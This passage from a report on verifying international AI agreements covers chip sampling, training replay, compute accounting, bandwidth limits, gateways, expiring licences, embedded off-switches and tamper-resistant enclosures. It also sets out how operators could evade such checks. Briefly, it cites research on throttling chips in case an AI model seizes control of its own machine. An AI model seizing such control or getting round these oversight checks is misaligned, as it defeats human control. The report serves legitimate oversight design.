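5. A cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the transcript to check that each checkpoint really leads to the next. It tells the inspectors whether the transcript is genuine and the run was within the rules, but does not show them the weights or data.

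Governments also track newly made chips so that nobody can build up a stock that inspectors never sample. If a developer can't explain a hash, inspectors have evidence of an undeclared training run.

The chance that at least one sampled chip took part in an undeclared run is

1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of chips in the undeclared run and n is the number sampled. Each chip has a probability of 1 − f of being innocent, so (1 − f)^n is the probability that all n are. If f is 1% and inspectors sample 300 chips, the result is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This is the same calculation as for finding missing chips in a registry.

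The formula leaves out the chance, which Shavit allows for, that a chip in the undeclared run holds no snapshot of it. If only half of those chips held one, a sample of 300 chips would include a snapshot of the run 78% of the time, and inspectors would need to sample about 600 to get back to 95%.

The number of inspections needed depends on how many chips exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP that used 29,000 H100s for 100 days would involve 0.14% of them. Inspectors would need to sample about 2,100 chips, or 21 a day worldwide during the run, for a 95% chance of finding one that was used in it. With the 10 million chips that Shavit assumed, about 1,000 would be enough. Either number is small for an international inspectorate, so the amount of sampling required probably wouldn't make the scheme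 fail.

The scheme's other requirements are harder to meet. The owner must be unable to alter the firmware, and both governments must trust the firmware even though one of them may control the company that designed the chip. They also need a shared cluster, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The host could try to steal the other side's weights, and either side could try to fake the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) still considers a mutually verified data centre workable, combined with special-purpose verification hardware in each country's own data centres.

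### Re-running part of a training run

The fifth step uses a method called proof-of-learning. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, describes the basic version. The developer records which data it used at each training step and saves intermediate states, and a verifier then replays some of the updates. The developer must commit to the whole record, for instance by handing over hashes of every checkpoint, before learning which parts the verifier will choose.

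Sampling also reduces the compute needed for this check. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 1% of them. Replaying 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified segment and takes 3% of the original compute. For a 10^26 FLOP run, the replay would still occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for nearly three months at 40% utilisation. If the developer falsified only one segment, for example to conceal a small set of forbidden data, the same check would miss it 97% of the time.

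An honest replay may also fail to match. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Thousands of chips that exchange results may add them in a different order each time. Software can also cause a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which is about re-running a finished model, cites a case in which different versions of a standard mathematics library gave slightly different results for the same function.

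If a verifier accepts replays that only approximately match, a cheat could hide small changes within the tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (2026) instead makes training exactly repeatable for a model with about 1 billion parameters by fixing the order of the data and of every addition. An auditor can replay the entire cluster's work on a single device, one chip's share at a time, and get the same result to the last bit. Recording hashes slowed training by about 5% on a single machine, from 42,100 to 40,000 tokens per second.

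Replaying frontier training this way would be slow. If 29,000 chips took ten seconds to run one training step, a single chip would need more than three days to repeat it. A trusted cluster would have to split up the replay while keeping the original order of additions.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that requires less replay. The trainer records quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training, and the verifier occasionally demands a replay to check them. The more replays the verifier demands, the more likely it is to reject a false record. The method can also show whether a particular piece of data was in the training set, which would help to enforce a ban on, say, data about dangerous pathogens. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and found that it added little work for the trainer.

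These prototypes are good evidence that replay works in ordinary multi-chip training, even though *OVIG* describes this as difficult when developers have optimised their software for speed. But the training runs were far smaller than those a treaty would cover. Even if the 2-billion-parameter model had trained on a trillion tokens, the run would have taken 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than one eight-thousandth of 10^26. Both projects also grew out of open research, where the trainer wants others to believe the results. A state could put enormous effort into faking a transcript, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial replay as an unsolved problem.

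Cryptography could in principle make replay unnecessary. The developer would provide a mathematical proof that it had performed the stated calculation, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights. According to *OVIG*, these proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A genuine transcript shows that one training run happened as declared. The same cluster could have done another run that the operator never mentioned. To rule this out, the operator has to show that declared work used up nearly all of the cluster's capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting, a term it takes from Baker. The verifier calculates

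unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified work − verified idle time

and compares the remainder with what a forbidden run would need.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. A 10^26 FLOP training run would normally take about 69 million chip-hours, but it could take as little as 14 million with 8-bit numbers and perfect utilisation. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for about 94% of the cluster's time. Accounting for only 80% would leave 43 million chip-hours, which is too few for a normal run but enough for the most efficient one.

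A state could also combine the unexplained chip-hours from several clusters. With 5% unexplained, one such cluster would leave 11 million chip-hours, too few for the forbidden run even at perfect efficiency, but five would leave 54 million. A developer could move the run from one site to the next, so the limit has to apply to all of a country's clusters together.

An operator could also hide other computing within the time it reports for declared work. Suppose it says that answering customers' questions took 100 hours, when efficient software would have needed 70. A replay would confirm every answer but wouldn't show what the chips did in the other 30 hours. Baker and colleagues therefore want better models of how fast a given job should run on a given cluster. An operator might also pad its declared work with duplicate calculations. Power meters can't yet resolve these uncertainties, because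 the same energy can correspond to very different amounts of computing.

Chips are much easier to account for when they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which operators shut down any hardware whose use they can't verify, and inspectors confirm that it stays off. This gives operators a strong reason to cooperate with less drastic checks, but weak verification technology would make an agreement more expensive because more chips would have to stay off.

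### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A verifier may not need to know exactly what chips are doing if they are physically unable to do large training runs. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text moves easily through a slow connection, so a model running on each group could still answer questions. Training across many groups would be inefficient, because the groups would have to exchange corrections to the model's parameters over the slow connections.

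Limiting a group of chips to a connection of 1 gigabit per second slows training with other groups far more than it slows serving customers. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one set of corrections in 16-bit numbers is a terabyte of data, which takes 2.2 hours to send over that connection, whereas a normal training step takes seconds. If the group instead serves customers at 100,000 tokens per second, and each token comes in about 200 bytes of packaging, as Cankaya and colleagues estimate for chatbot traffic, the text uses only about a sixth of the connection. One group of 128 H100s training alone would need 62 years for a 10^26 FLOP run.

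Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, and inspectors would not need to see any code, though they would need physical access to make sure nobody had added a cable. The main threat is new training methods that let groups of chips work separately for long periods between exchanges. If one exchange a day were enough, the developer would lose less than a tenth of its time to the connection in the example. A bandwidth limit therefore works only against the training methods its designers anticipated, so regulators would have to revise it as methods improve.

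### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A "Secure Gateway Device" would hash everything that passes through and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would store the data. Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes, and the operator would deliver the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would re-run the declared model on the recorded inputs and check that it produced the recorded outputs.

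The calculation is the same as for sampled chips. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the amount of traffic.

Both sides have to trust the device, but no known test can guarantee that a processor contains no hidden flaw. Cankaya and colleagues therefore avoid relying on any shared processor. Glass splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so the operator can watch the verifier's line and confirm that it carries only the expected hashes. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages and replaces technical fields that an operator could use to smuggle out data. Both sides help generate the random numbers for this, so neither can control the result.

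Nobody has built the gateway yet, but its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building, but would not directly stop anyone from training one. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision and fit on a pocket-sized drive, so guards and cameras would have to cover the doors.

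### How ready the methods are

| Method | What researchers have shown | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of training | *OPEN-1B*: a model with about 1 billion parameters | Frontier scale, with secret weights and data |
| Fingerprints and occasional replay | Liu and Sharma: models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Tests against a state that is trying to cheat |
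| Compute accounting | Tests of energy use on single chips | A reliable total for a whole cluster |
| Bandwidth limits | Analysis only | A trial in a working data centre |
| Hashing a data centre's traffic | A design by Cankaya and colleagues | A working device |
| Cluster that both sides trust | Proposals only | A site, secure hardware and agreed rules |

Baker and colleagues address these gaps by combining methods. They describe six layers of verification that could each, in principle, cover all four of the verifier's tasks. The layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, physical sensors backed by replay, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The last three could start with relatively little preparation. Until much more research is done, an operator could probably get around the three technical layers.

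If each layer independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, three layers would expose it 88% of the time and six would expose it 98%. But the three personnel layers could easily fail together, because a state could weaken them all by employing only a few loyal staff. The technical layers are worth developing mainly because they don't depend on people revealing what they know.

Existing plans for agreements still rely heavily on people. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. They also argue that, as dangerous models take less compute to train, searches for hidden chips will fail before any of the checks on known chips do.

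### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

The proposed institutions differ in how much they require of China. Belfield proposes building an international agency in stages. Government testing institutes would first compare their methods, international summits would turn the best into standards, and the agency would then monitor compliance remotely before trying inspections. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would promote the technology as well as police it, so that members would benefit from joining.

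Its inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check only whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips. Belfield justifies this restraint by pointing to the 1990s, when the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The few countries that make the chips and the equipment used to make them could enforce this. Because chips become outdated within a few years, a country couldn't escape the rule for long by stockpiling them. A registry of chips could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

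Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to set up but much less useful for reassuring rivals. Access to chips is a strong incentive for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import them in large numbers. The incentive is weaker for China, which already faces export controls and is building its own supply chain.

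### The off switch and the halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superhuman AI to lead to human extinction by default, proposes a much stricter regime that would include China. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), distinguishes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development on demand, from a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. Governments that see no need for a halt today could still want the ability to impose one, for instance after a terrorist attack that used AI. MIRI acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

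MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, gives the leading role to a coalition headed by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, while keeping today's safe applications available. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Barnett and colleagues, also at MIRI, rated how ready the necessary measures were in 2025. They rated inspections, tracking chip shipments, and confirming that a chip factory has closed "high", meaning there was no technological hurdle. They rated monitoring through features inside the chips and software that monitors AI work "low", meaning no working prototype existed.

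Monitoring and restriction at the level of the data centre were also rated "high", which seems too generous. The category includes both bandwidth limits and classifying work from outside measurements. Scher and Thiergart, writing for the same institute, had concluded that such classification was likely to be difficult if a state tried to disguise its work. Switching off a data centre is certainly feasible, but nobody has shown that outsiders can reliably identify disguised work inside a running one.

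The ratings suggest that crude rules are easier to verify than precise ones. Rival states could check a ban on making new AI chips by watching a few dozen advanced factories, without access to model weights or code. A rule that allowed all AI work except training runs above 10^26 FLOP would do far less economic damage, but verifying it would depend on replay, accounting and a trusted cluster. Governments that want the milder rule therefore have more reason to pay for verification research than those that want a complete halt.

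### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Both kinds of proposal borrow from nuclear arms control. The IAEA tracks declared nuclear material through each facility, sends inspectors, runs cameras, tests environmental samples and studies satellite images, as Ansari summarises. AI chips suit parts of this model because they are scarce, expensive and countable, and their supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. According to Belfield, each sensitive item on the international nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

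Some critics reply that AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that a finished model is intangible, but training it takes huge amounts of equipment and power. This is a good answer as long as frontier training stays large. But model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied, and the answer doesn't help once someone has copied them.

Chips also differ from uranium in what inspectors can learn about the past. Missing uranium is still missing a year later, and inspectors can find traces of it that remain in a building. An unused chip-hour can't be recovered, and a chip that spent last month training a forbidden model looks the same as one that served a chatbot. Shavit's snapshots are meant to leave a trace for later inspections, but inspectors will have none to find if the operator can prevent the chip from saving them.

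Nuclear inspectors also have a clearer standard to apply than chip inspectors would. They can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and the amount needed for a bomb changes little. The same chips can train permitted and forbidden AI models, and the compute needed to reach a given level of danger falls every year. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend asking at what threshold each enforcement method would stop working.

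An AI agreement would also differ from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in who inspects whom. That treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires the other members to accept inspections. An AI agreement that reassured both Washington and Beijing would require each to open its most valuable sites to inspection. The better precedent is a treaty between equals such as New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear bases. But those inspectors counted missiles and warheads, while inspectors of AI chips would need to establish how the chips had been used since the last visit.

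Kimpson cites research on verifying warheads, which is closer to the technical problem. An inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. One approach compares the object's radiation with a stored reading from a known warhead, behind a barrier that reveals only whether the two match. The trusted cluster in Shavit's scheme would serve the same purpose as the barrier, but it would have to check months of calculations instead of a single reading.

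The IAEA's history also suggests that an AI agency could take a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. The Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory delayed arms control for years, and its first agreements with the United States relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Belfield takes this as a reason to proceed gradually. But if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, thirteen years is far too long to wait for the first serious inspections.

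### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter requesting this kind of capability. It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter sought the ability to slow development, much as MIRI wants governments to build an off switch before they decide whether to use it.

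In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later in November, proposed US legislation under which evaluators would work inside the companies and the government could block risky training. These evaluators could learn things that no meter or hash reveals. But China would have little reason to trust inspectors who answered to Washington, so their findings could serve as evidence for an international agreement only if foreign or neutral inspectors had some way to check them.

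Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This rule would limit what a company does with a finished model, so a verifier could not tell from records of training compute whether the company had obeyed it. The verifier would need to know which model was running on the company's chips and what it was working on. Re-running samples of inference could help identify the model, but finding out what it was working on would require access to some of the company's most sensitive research.

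*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a full pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. With the methods available in 2026, the US and China could verify a freeze most credibly if it were crude, with chips switched off and inspectors on site.

Verification would also not settle the terms of a deal. Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If he is right, the two governments would still have to negotiate how much computing power each could keep, even with perfect inspections.

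## Security features in AI chips

Verifying a freeze takes little technology if every chip is switched off, but any rule that lets chips keep running requires evidence from inside the machines, where the operator controls the software. The chips could supply some of that evidence. Leading AI chips already contain part of the necessary circuitry, because customers who rent machines want protection from the machines' owners. Researchers have proposed adding features that would produce records a verifier can trust, and others that would slow or stop a chip if its owner breaks a rule.

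### What an H100 already has

When Nvidia makes an H100, it burns a secret key into the chip. A signature made with this key identifies the chip. Each time the chip starts, *secure boot* blocks any firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature.

The H100 also supports confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated area called a *trusted execution environment*. Even an operator with full control of the operating system cannot access this area. A hospital could use it to analyse patient records on a rented chip without showing them to the cloud provider.

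*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that similar features are common elsewhere. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games use them to prevent cheating. CNAS concluded that AI chips had some of the components governments would need and that chipmakers could probably add the rest with moderate effort. The main difficulty would be protecting those components from a determined owner.

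### One attestation exchange

Attestation is the procedure by which a chip proves its identity and the firmware it is running. Suppose an AI developer wants to send secret model weights to a rented H100:

1. The developer's software sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip hashes its firmware and settings. It puts the hashes and the random number into a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the secret burned in at manufacture.
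3. The developer's software checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate for that chip. This rules out a program that merely imitates an H100.
4. The software checks that the report contains the random number it has just sent. Otherwise the operator could change the firmware and replay an old report.
5. The software compares the hashes with those of approved firmware. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection and sends the weights.

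A regulator could follow the same steps, but would learn what the chip loaded and very little about what it did next. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are extending the method to training. Keys in the server's main processor and its GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs all the code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. Like a training transcript, the logs document declared work but don't rule out other work.

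The method also depends on the keys staying secret. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken such protections, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that some of the people who defeated leading companies' security features worked alone on small budgets. Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A cloud customer may accept that risk because a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose its business, but a treaty verifier has to assume that the machine's owner is the attacker. Fixing a flaw in the silicon may require replacing millions of chips.

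### From one chip to a rack

Nvidia's products now support confidential computing across more than one GPU at a time. Older papers say it covers only one, and Ansari repeated this in April 2026 as the technology's central limitation.

| Nvidia product | GPUs in one protected environment | Encrypted links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8 | No |
| B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Yes |
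| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | Yes |

On the H100 and H200, Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one protected environment, and attestation covers the switches too. The mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to save time. The B200 at first allowed only one GPU per environment, according to earlier Nvidia release notes, but Nvidia now supports up to eight with encrypted links. The company reports that inference runs at up to 98% of its unprotected speed, but training moves much more data between chips.

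The Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia says is in full production, extends protection to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview, a trade publication, calls it the first platform to cover a whole rack, with every internal connection encrypted.

A frontier training run still needs many racks. Nvidia is working on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 380 racks. A verifier could easily check 380 attestation reports, but would also need to know that the racks exchanged data only with one another. Amazon has been developing network cards that encrypt all the traffic between its servers, which would help. Physical attacks are therefore now a bigger barrier to using confidential computing for verification than the number of chips.

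### Counting operations

AI chips have built-in counters that can help detect training, and those on the H100 also record how many arithmetic operations the chip performs. Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggested adapting these counters for governance and adding logic that enforces a maximum set by a licence. Ansari, who summarises the RAND report, considers this the cheapest way to measure compute on a chip but the weakest. Engineers built the counters for debugging, and a chip's owner can access them through the firmware.

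A counter on one chip also doesn't show which model the operations went into. Laws such as SB 53 set thresholds for a model, so a regulator would have to combine counts from thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result they pass on, recording how much computation went into that result.

The receipts have to record where the work came from, because otherwise adding them up can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does five units of work and sends the result to chips B and C, which each do one more unit and send their results to D. The receipts from B and C each show six units, which adds up to twelve, although the three chips did only seven. If the receipts record the source of the work, the system could combine them into a statement that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without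 revealing the exact figure or anything else about the run.

Distillation trains a smaller model on text written by a larger one. An on-chip count of computation would miss it, as a reporting rule does, unless that text came with its own record of computation.

### Licences that expire

A regulator can't reliably switch off a distant chip by sending it a signal, because the owner can disconnect the chip. An expiring licence avoids this problem by making the chip stop working unless it receives regular permission. Researchers call this *offline licensing*, since the chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator.

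*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence check that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chip would need secure boot, so that the owner can't install firmware without the check. It would also need rollback protection, to stop the owner from returning to an older signed version, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power, to record which licences the owner has used. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features.

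CNAS proposed a more secure version for new chips. A hardened security module would stop the chip from working unless its licence and firmware were both up to date, so owners could not avoid installing security fixes. Belfield proposed that members of the proposed Secure Chips Agreement require a similar processor, so that a chip diverted to a forbidden buyer would soon become useless.

In the RAND version, a chip whose licence has expired still runs, but at 1% of its performance. Intel already does something similar by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. At 1% performance, 29,000 H100s would need 27 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run that they could otherwise finish in 100 days, but each chip could still do small jobs.

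The length of the licence is a compromise. If a regulator withdrew consent just after renewing a 90-day licence, the developer could complete 90 days of a 100-day training run before the chips stopped. A one-day licence would prevent this, but a failure at the licensing office would shut down every law-abiding data centre within a day.

A firmware check is also a single point of failure. An attacker who gets altered firmware past secure boot, or steals the regulator's signing key, removes the licence requirement.

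### Limits on networking

Chips could also limit how they connect to one another. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for public comment on restricting communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. RAND's version, Fixed Set, would let a chip communicate at high speed only with chips a regulator had approved in advance. This limit would stay with the chip if someone resold or smuggled it, unlike a limit on a building's cables.

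The effect of such a limit depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group. If a group of 128 chips shared a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, a terabyte of corrections to a large model would take 17 minutes to leave the group. If each chip had its own limit of 1 gigabyte per second, the chips could divide the data and send it in eight seconds. That is close to the length of a normal training step, so a per-chip limit would do little to stop groups from training together.

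On-chip limits on communication speed, like limits on a building's cables, would become less effective as training methods come to need less communication. Ansari found no analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing other large computing jobs, and rated on-chip limits "speculative".

### Thousands of off-switches

A single licence check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each with its own check. A block would work as follows:

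1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
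4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls, such as a switch that routes data left or right.

Because the allowance counts operations rather than days, an owner couldn't extend it by tampering with a clock. The blocks also contain no secret for an attacker to extract, because they check licences with a public key, which can't create them. Reusing an old licence would work only if a block generated the same random number twice. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit number matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

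The blocks would take up very little of the chip. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

of its transistors. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once each block includes protection against leaking information and against deliberate electrical faults. The first kind of protection matters less in a block with no secrets. Even if the safeguards quadrupled the size of every block, the total would be only 2% of the chip.

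An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but Petrie's design requires them to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Someone with the right equipment might manage this on a few chips. Petrie wants to stop people from unlocking 10,000 or more, which would take tens of millions of separate repairs.

Repeating a security block doesn't protect against a mistake that every copy shares, so Petrie recommends putting several designs on each chip, including some that would stay secure even if a quantum computer could forge signatures. One design uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Guessing them would take up to 2^25 attempts,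 or about a year at one per second.

The number of blocks also creates practical problems. Each block needs its own licence, so a cluster of 29,000 chips would need 290 million licences at every renewal. Blocks could also fail by accident, and a single faulty block could corrupt a chip's results. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips would lose at least one that year. The real failure rate is unknown because the design has not yet been tried in silicon.

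### Slowing a chip gradually

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton (2026) propose a control that would slow an AI chip by degrees, rather than only switch it off, by restricting the chip's access to its memory. They are mainly worried about an AI model that has gained control of the software on its own machine, so the mechanism would sit in the hardware, where no software can reach it.

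In a simulation of an Nvidia A100, cutting one part of the chip's cache, a small store of fast memory, to an eighth of its size reduced the speed at which a model read prompts by 80%, but hardly affected the speed at which it generated answers. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed answer generation instead. A regulator could therefore slow one kind of work more than another. These controls would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible number for a GPU, and take effect in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

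The paper does not specify how anyone would decide that a model had become dangerous. One option is a signed order from a trusted authority, but an attacker could try to block it. Combining the throttle with an expiring licence would avoid this problem, because the chip would slow down if no permission arrived.

Throttling would be a fairly weak limit on training. The simulations covered only inference, but if training slowed by the same 80%, a 100-day run would take 500 days, and a developer with five times as many chips could still finish in 100 days. An 80% cut is better suited to gaining time for an investigation, which is closer to what Ma and Forzani intended.

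### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal would put a second processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a protective enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues, calls the combination FlexHEG. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the machine and have access to all the data and instructions that pass between them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the secret keys and, optionally, destroyed the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

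One device could support many different rules because its software could change. It could issue the receipts needed to count a model's training compute, or record hashes of the training data. Two governments could test a model together without one revealing the model or the other revealing the test questions. Researchers have already tried this with existing confidential computing. The processor could also check a chip's location, or encrypt a model so that it would run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place.

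The same processor could enforce rules, such as blocking training above a compute limit, or requiring safety tests during training and halting the run if the model exceeded a set score. The designers also describe *binding commitments*, in which an owner accepts a rule and can't cancel it for a fixed period. Two rival companies could each make such a commitment on condition that the other did the same.

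Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put the processor. Building it into the AI chip would be the most secure but the slowest option. Nvidia's GPUs already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and a firmware update could let one of them serve this purpose, but outsiders would find a proprietary chip hard to audit. A network card is a promising compromise because data centres can replace it and another company could make it. Work that stayed inside one server would not pass through the card, but a server with eight H100s would need almost 1,000 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run.

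The guarantee processor could also check the AI chip's results. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The processor could then redo about 0.5% of the calculations, chosen at random, enough to detect a chip that regularly misreported its calculations.

Security features would have some cost for developers. Petrie and Aarne guess that data-centre owners would normally accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, and perhaps 5% if the law required it. Ansari notes that nobody has published a figure for how much a guarantee processor would slow an AI chip if all the chip's data had to pass through the processor.

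Building an enclosure to protect AI chips from physical attack is another unsolved problem. Four devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, have the highest US government rating for resisting physical attack. Their enclosures protect cryptographic processors, and engineers would have to adapt them for AI chips, which give off far more heat. It is also unclear whether the enclosures would withstand an attack by a state.

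Rival governments would have to trust the factory as well. Someone could add a hidden flaw while designing or making the processor. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique protects against this well enough. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that enclosures are harder to trust than code, because mathematicians can prove that some programs are correct but have no comparable method for physical defences.

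Even a perfect guarantee processor would have limits. A company might use AI to search software for security flaws to repair them, and a criminal might run the same search to exploit them. The calculations could be identical, so the processor couldn't distinguish between the two uses. It also couldn't control chips made without it.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A *tamper-evident* device shows traces if someone has interfered with it, like a jar with a safety seal. A *tamper-responsive* device reacts to interference, for instance by erasing its keys. A *tamper-proof* device would resist every attack, a standard engineers can approach but can't guarantee.

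How much protection a security feature needs depends on its purpose. If a chip only keeps records, an owner who breaks into it gains nothing unless the break-in stays secret, so tamper evidence is enough. If the chip enforces a rule, the owner may be willing to break in openly and use the chip, so it has to disable itself before the owner gets past the protection.

Tamper evidence also works only if inspectors visit, but they can check a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and secretly alters 29,000 of them for a hidden training run. If inspectors check 100 at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the seals reveal only half of all break-ins, inspectors would need to check about 200 to have the same chance of detecting one. Sampling fails if the country finds a way to alter chips without ever leaving a trace, because it could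 then do so to all 29,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend combining different kinds of seals with cameras, which most data centres already have.

Some designs both reveal tampering and respond to it. A conductive mesh in the wall of the enclosure has slightly different electrical properties in every device, and the chip can derive its secret key from them. Cutting the mesh changes these properties, so the chip can no longer derive the key it needs to sign reports. This design needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

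Ansari argues that the standard of protection should depend on the attacker. A company avoiding licence fees will mostly look for software flaws, which current techniques can address. A well-funded criminal group may attack some chips physically. Against both, the protection has to make cheating cost more than obeying. A state with specialist laboratories could probably defeat any individual chip but would struggle to do this thousands of times, so the aim is to ensure that its attacks leave evidence. Evidence of tampering has no value for smuggled chips, because inspectors will never see them, so only a feature that stops the chip from working would help.

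CNAS recommended introducing protection in stages. Chipmakers would first use firmware to add licences to chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. They would then make chips tamper-evident, and later work towards tamper-proof designs that need fewer inspections.

### How ready the features are

Ansari reviewed the published proposals and sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Seven monitor compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some have versions at more than one level.

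| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' records, inspections, export controls |
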